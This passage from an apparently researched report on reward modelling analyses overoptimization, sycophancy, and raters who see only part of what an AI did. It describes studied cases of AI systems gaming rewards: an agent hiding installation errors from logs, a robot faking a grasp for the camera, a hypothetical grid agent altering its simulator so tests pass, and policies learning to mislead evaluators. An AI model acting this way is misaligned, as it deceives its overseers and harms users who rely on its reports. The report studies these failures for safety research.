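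For instance, suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², and that the highest scores are all due to errors in the reward model. One answer in a trillion then scores above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in every 100,000 raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, although the other 99,999 answers are as good as before. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.00015 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small divergence. They call the result catastrophic, though their theorem shows only that the true reward ends up no better than at the start.

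Errors with light tails are much less dangerous. If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This extends the earlier result about normally distributed noise.

The researchers examined two public reward models, including Starling-7B, to see which case applies in practice. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on text from a chatbot, and a search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. A policy that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original policy to gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The researchers warn that future reward models might have heavier tails, and that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Measuring accuracy would not reveal errors this rare, but capping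 the reward rules out this particular failure.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues ask for something developers might actually achieve: a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. For any new policy that does only things the starting policy sometimes does, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

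Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the starting policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is calculated by averaging the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one over the new policy's outputs, then subtracting 1. It increases much more than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. In the heavy-tail example, where the KL divergence was almost zero, χ² is about 100.

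For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table applies the theorem to this case, assuming normally distributed proxy scores.

| Draws (n) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.42 | 0.71 | none |
| 16 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.66 | none |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | none | none |

If the true reward is also normally distributed, these correlations correspond to accuracies of about 86% and 67%. The guarantee holds for more draws with the more accurate proxy, but it still stops holding before 64 draws. The actual gain could be much larger than the guaranteed gain. With independent normal noise, it would be about 2.1 standard deviations at n = 64 and r = 0.9. The guarantee is weaker because it has to cover the worst errors compatible with the correlation.

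The theorem suggests penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried both. They trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and to 16.9 with a χ² penalty, so having a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two.

The type of penalty mattered more in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on cost. Slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on individual doses left patients about as well off as the starting policy did. A χ² penalty on both the policy's actions and the situations it reached closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The same could apply to AI agents that take many steps. However, the researchers report results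 for each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer cannot observe.

### How much information does a safe reward need?

In the most pessimistic result, the safety requirement is an amount of information rather than a limit on errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want.

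They measure this in bits, as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons can supply at most a million bits if whoever selects the pairs doesn't know the raters' preferences. Anything the reward model has already learned about people from ordinary text also counts toward the total.

In this model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works and which outcomes it can bring about. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

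Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set between two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best a capable agent can achieve for people while maximizing a reward unrelated to their preferences. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value.

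A simplified case shows what the bits are needed for. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will bring about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For this outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. A random proxy would do so in about one group in a thousand. Raising that to one half takes about 4 bits per group. Information about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designer must supply about 4 million bits in total.

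The general theorem has the same form:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Here a is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of performance at that baseline. D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/a is roughly the number of alternatives the designer has to provide in case the first is impossible.

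Marklund and colleagues illustrate how much a designer would have to specify with the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. If its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests, the agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list. An outcome here is a complete record of future events, so specifying one might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions.

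The theorem depends on several strong conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.
- Which outcomes are attainable is independent of which ones are good.
- The agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly.
- The proxy depends only on outcomes, and nobody changes it.

Under the first condition, learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one, but reward models are trained to generalize. A second version of the theorem therefore lets all the outcomes in a known group share one reward. The value of a then depends on how often the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/a remains enormous if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work. This argument seems to be the weakest step, because a broad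 group such as "the grid keeps running within its present safety limits" might be attainable in almost every environment by one route or another, which would bring 1/a close to 1.

The third condition doesn't describe current systems well. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximizing an outcome-based reward, although it might behave as if it were.

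They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it useful, and not just harmless. Suppose the agent maximizes

λ × average proxy reward − KL(agent's choice of policy ‖ best uninformed policies)

where λ sets the strength of optimization, much like 1/β in the usual training objective. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that budget and a λ above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem needs only finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law", and it fits the experiments in which gold reward rises before it falls. But the theorem doesn't say how to find the right λ or how large the gain would be, and it promises only that a suitable proxy exists.

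*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other baselines. The first is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The second, "orthogonal value", is the value a very simple process unrelated to people's preferences would produce, such as filling a city in the game Minecraft with random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it falls below the first baseline by at least half the difference between the two. In the paper's small gridworld example, the baselines are about 7.8 and 0, so the cutoff is about 3.9. This definition distinguishes a catastrophe from minor damage, such as a broken vase, and from the even worse result a malicious agent would aim for.

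This paper defines catastrophe but doesn't change the estimate of how many bits a safe reward needs. However, it stresses that the present state of the world already reflects what people want. If so, the outcomes within an agent's reach may be better than a random selection, which casts doubt on the second condition of the theorem about bits.

### Ensembles, pessimism and retraining

Some remedies make optimization safer without making any single reward model more accurate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and combined the five scores for each answer in several ways. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 1, while one gives the fabricated answer C a score of 8 and the others give it 0. C has the higher average, at 1.6, but A ranks higher if we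 use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

Coste and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. The reward models were only 60 to 75% accurate, but with either cautious rule the gold reward did not decline under best-of-n, up to 12,500 draws. With an ensemble, the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

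With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. However, an ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If all five models had learned from the same data that citations are a good sign, all five might give C a high score.

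Later work on pessimism achieved a similar benefit with a single reward model. Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that uses a χ² penalty to limit how much more likely any answer can become. They prove that its performance does not degrade as the number of draws grows, and that it comes as close to the best answers as the limit allows. Their tests on school mathematics problems supported this and showed the same pattern as in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Developers still have to choose the strength of the penalty, and when good answers are rare, the limit itself can cause a large loss in performance.

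Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2, directly addresses the reward model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats each round as a search for errors that the latest policy would exploit, so the reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the theorem about bits both assume that the proxy is fixed, but retraining changes it.

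Retraining can only correct errors that people notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that as policies and the models that evaluate them adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. If raters never look up the study that C cites, they will keep judging C to be a good answer in each new round of comparisons.

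## If a reward model predicted human judgments perfectly, would the result be what people intend?

A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce all their oversights. It would still score answer A one point above answer B, because 73 of the hundred raters chose A. Assuming perfect prediction removes estimation error, which lets us test step (c) of the argument by itself, namely whether the raters' standard matches what people intend. The two can differ because raters favour answers that look good, raters see only part of what happened, pooled votes hide disagreement, or choices don't show the reasons behind them.

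### Raters favour answers that look good

An answer can look good because it agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025 because of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

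Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement against truth by comparing answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 drafts. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A reward model that predicted those crowdworkers' choices more accurately would reproduce their mistakes more accurately too.

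Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, with no limits on what it can represent. Suppose a user wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril. The starting policy agrees half the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. As with answers A and B, training can turn this mild preference into near-certain agreement even when the reward model has no error. At β = 0.1, the trained policy agrees 98% of the time.

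The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction, so one strongly preferred correction can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement. Suppose the policy can write ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer agreement to nine of them 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which explains the risk clearly, to agreement 99% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet training at β = 1 cuts the policy's rate of agreement from 50% to 9%, because the tenth correction scores 4.6 points above agreement.

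Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-n then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers conclude that sycophancy reflects people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theorems support this where raters are biased, but the public reward models also have errors of their own, which may explain why they favoured agreement on some of the questions.

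Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the raters' choices directly and found a weaker bias. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, and its grades matched human labels on about 92% of the examples they checked. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

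Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it by 2.3. A reward model that predicted human preferences perfectly would therefore reward or penalise flattery depending on whose preferences it predicted.

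Some sycophancy also starts before anyone collects preference data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. When the user objected to an answer they had already given, those models mostly kept it. Every later version gave way more often, including those trained only to imitate demonstrations. Correcting the raters' bias would therefore leave some sycophancy in place.

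### Raters see only part of what happened

Raters can correctly judge what they see and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one task in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More votes on clips from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

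In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the same problem for software agents. In their main example, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose the installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 to the user, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user discovers it later and has no message to work from. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the rater's expected value for an empty log is −0.2.

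| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Installs but hides errors | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.20 |

A reward model that predicts this rater perfectly will train the agent to hide errors. Installing openly would look better to the rater only if an empty log made them suspect a hidden failure more than half the time.

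If raters are too suspicious and assume that the agent did nothing when the log shows nothing, the agent may learn to fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when the policy that looks best to raters is not the best policy, it must differ from the best policy in one of two ways, or both: raters overestimate it more, or it gives up real value so that they underestimate it less. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see.

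The discrepancy would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about what they couldn't see, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. They cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead raters who had little time.

If developers knew what raters believe when they see each log, they could correct for those beliefs. In three of four small simulations, this correction led to the best policy where ordinary training had not, although the researchers attributed one of these three results to luck. But a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so even with unlimited data, developers cannot tell from votes on logs how much raters would value each kind of success separately.

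### Pooled votes hide disagreement

Reward models usually learn from many people's votes without a record of who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but seriously harms those who need the grant.

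Suppose 51% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.31 for A and 0.75 for B. A reward model that predicted users' choices perfectly would still rank A first, because 51% of users prefer it.

The predictor scores A only 0.04 points above B, but it would give the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answer however small the gap is. If the policy gives A and B equally often, the best of 16 draws is A more than 99.99% of the time.

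With more than two answers, the result depends on what else raters compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average share of votes against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose the data also include a third answer that both groups like less than B, but that the 49% prefer to A. A wins 51% of the votes in both its comparisons. B wins 49% against A and 100% against the third answer, an average of 74.5%, so B now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results, and the reward model now wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A, though in this case the error serves users better.

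The Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 51% pretended to like the new answer better than B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would be first again.

Pooling does little harm when people's tastes vary in the same random way for every answer, because the ranking then matches average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Average value is also a debatable goal, because it requires comparing how much different people care, and the researchers warn that serving those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

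### Choices do not show the reasons behind them

Even if we could perfectly predict the choices of a single person who sees everything, we might still not know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any set of wants is consistent with it, given a suitable account of how the person reasons.

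A rater who chose A, the wrong ibuprofen answer, may want users to be safe but have believed a false claim. She may instead want a confident answer, true or not, and have chosen what she wanted. Or she may want the reverse of everything we would assume and always act against her own wants, which would produce the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the wants and the reasoning adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first. Some absurd explanations are even simpler because they need no separate account of human error. One is that people want exactly what they do at every moment. The argument depends partly on how one measures simplicity, but the measures that would avoid the problem seem contrived. An observer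 therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes, and these cannot come from observation alone.

This is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because people constantly make such assumptions and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, often agree about who is being irrational. Developers need not take the reversed rater seriously, but the choice between the first two explanations matters, since the first favours B and the second favours A. The same question arises when raters prefer agreement, which might be a bias to correct or a wish for support that should be respected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not have settled this from the votes, so they had to decide when agreement was appropriate before they could measure sycophancy.

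### What should AI be aligned with?

So far, this report has used intent as the standard that raters' judgments fall short of, but philosophers disagree about whether it is the right standard. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with. The table applies them to a user who asks about ibuprofen.

| Target | What the assistant would do | A difficulty |
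|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer the question exactly as worded | Literal obedience can defeat the user's purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Help relieve the pain without harming the kidneys | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Give the kind of answer the user usually picks | Choices can reflect ignorance, addiction or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | Give the answer the user would pick if rational and aware of the risk | Informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
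| Interests | Do what is best for the user | What is best for one person may wrong another |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as the user or society sees it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Preference data are closest to revealed preferences, although raters often choose on behalf of someone else. A perfect reward model would therefore reach the third target, but the user in the ibuprofen example had the second or fourth in mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

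Gabriel favours values, partly because they can combine respect for a user's directions with limits that protect other people. Designers would look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, rather than having to discover the true moral theory. Human rights are one candidate. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that this notion of values is too vague to put into practice, and defines values instead as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Developers can then ask raters which criteria they used. Their answers would distinguish someone who chose A for its clarity from someone who chose it because they trusted its medical claim, even though both cast the same vote.

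In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the basic target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with time and context, and that some options may not be comparable at all. A score that ranks every pair of answers would then describe a complete ordering that nobody has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They argue that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

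A pharmacist's job shows how such a standard differs from popularity. Most customers might like a quick "yes", but a pharmacist who gives one without mentioning the kidney risk has done the job badly. Someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and that person may be biased or see only part of the evidence. But that question is narrower than which answer the person prefers overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current practice for confusing judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. A rater could say that B is what a good pharmacist would tell the customer and still enjoy reading A more.

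### Which gaps can developers narrow?

A defender of preference learning can reply that developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what help to give them. Better instructions mainly make raters less likely to reward answers for looking good. They also make choices easier to interpret, because a rater told to put accuracy first probably chose on that basis. Sharma and colleagues found that a similar instruction works on a reward model: when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored, best-of-n selected less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently already distinguish some of the truthful answers, but its scores had reflected a different standard. Instructions can also have too strong an effect. InstructGPT learned to hedge, apparently because OpenAI had told contractors to reward humility.

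Expert raters narrow the same gap when it comes from missing knowledge. Pharmacists, for example, would presumably give B most of the hundred votes. But their expertise would not reveal an error message that the agent had hidden. Adding more raters cancels out only the mistakes that differ between them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction. Checks for disagreement between raters would then miss the bias.

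An AI assistant can help when raters lack knowledge or evidence. It could look up the study that C cites, or read thousands of lines of log for a rater who has five minutes. Lang and colleagues also suggest spending extra resources to observe some cases fully, and letting raters question the policy about what happened. Questioning helps only if the policy's answers reveal what it has detected, and no one yet knows how to ensure that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes a new risk if an AI judge replaces the raters, which is that the reward then reflects another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

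Disagreement between groups needs a different remedy. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and the range widens when raters seem to apply different standards. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the votes preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the method still learns from votes, so it cannot generally recover how much the 49% care about B.

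Written principles can narrow three of the gaps. Designers can use them to tell judges not to reward mere agreement, to set out in advance how to treat a minority with a lot at stake, and to supply assumptions about people's mistakes that can't be settled from their choices alone. But principles don't give anyone a better view of what happened. Their wording also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this by training a small language model with AI judges. They chose values such as empathy and supportiveness because these were likely to encourage sycophancy, then wrote scoring rules that either emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the rules that emphasized these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement.

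Principles also leave out a lot of detail, which is the best reason to keep collecting people's choices. Thousands of votes can show how long a chatbot's explanation of kidney risk should be, which "be honest and kind" does not specify. People who say they want thorough answers may choose short ones every time, and the stated ideal isn't obviously the better guide. Gabriel rejects revealed preferences as the final target, but grants that they rest on data an assistant can obtain and can help it avoid doing things that nobody wants. Votes are probably most reliable on matters such as tone and length, where readers can see everything relevant and have similar needs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar condition with an economic model, finding that preference training makes people better off when the objective is stable and matches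 true quality, but can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from it.

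## In which cases did higher preference scores come with worse outcomes?

Researchers and companies have documented the five cases below, in which a system scored better on some measure of what people like while something else they cared about got worse. The cases include a laboratory experiment on summaries and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Different steps of the argument failed in different cases, and some cases did not involve a learned preference model.

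### Summaries that people stopped liking

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries raters would prefer, then used PPO to train a policy to maximize the predicted score. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained several policies on it with progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

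As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that the policy's summaries would win increasingly often. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but then their preference fell well below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' choices. One of the heavily optimized policies had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the two policies the team finally adopted had moved 18 and 14 nats. Gao and colleagues later traced similar curves with a gold reward model, but in this experiment people judged the summaries.

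Step (a) failed, because the reward model did not rank the policy's new outputs as people did. A larger, later version did very well on ordinary tests. When people made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred that version 84% of the time. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. If an improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred that version 76% of the time. A bias like this reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary summaries, but a policy can exploit it in every summary it writes.

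The same experiments also provide some of the best early evidence for preference learning. With moderate optimization, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries. The researchers also optimized ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models, so the learned rewards were exploitable, but less so than ROUGE.

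The declining curve came from an early reward model, trained on about three quarters of the final data. According to the team's published counts, about 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the final dataset involved summaries from policies trained against that early model. Defenders of preference learning recommend this kind of repeated correction, but the published PPO curve covers only the early model, so we don't know how much further PPO could have optimized against the final one.

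In an earlier project on summaries, raters were satisfied with the results but the researchers thought the quality was fairly low, which is a failure of step (c). Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

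In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI trains such models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data.

Before release, OpenAI's new model did well on most offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who were given the model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the chatbot, but it has not published the figures for this update.

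The model became less likely to disagree with users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

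The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, in a fuller account that it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

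Under the usual training objective, several changes that are harmless on their own can add up to such a visible failure. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the main signal, and each of three changes shifts the gap 0.4 points towards flattery. Suppose also that the starting policy gives the two answers equally often and β = 0.1.

| Changes included | Score of flattering answer minus candid answer | Flattering answers after training |
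|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | less than 0.01% |
| One | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 12% |
| Three | +0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see almost no flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not released the data that would show whether its update worked this way.

If OpenAI's account is right, the failure was mainly at step (c). A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but the answer may not have served them well. The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the difference because they also relied on what users liked. However, OpenAI has not said whether a learned model predicted the thumbs ratings, or how accurate any such model was, so we can't tell from this case whether estimating preferences more accurately would have helped or made the flattery worse.

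### Answers that were wrong but convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch. (A different team compared the ten reward models in an earlier section.) They chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

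For the questions, the researchers optimized the policy against two learned reward models in separate runs. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they wrote the reward by hand. A program earned a point if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. They intended this to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators.

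The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. They approved more of the policy's outputs after RLHF, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
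| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, hand-written reward | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. When arguing for a wrong answer, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original policy's program, which passed 58% of the full set, failed the student's first test.

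On this reading, step (c) failed, because training raised people's approval without improving what they were trying to judge. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code for the question task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check an argument against it. The policy was given only the beginning, because the code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can learn to write convincing answers much more easily than correct ones.

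Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the reward model and the policy the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the policy to reason before answering. This time, RLHF raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

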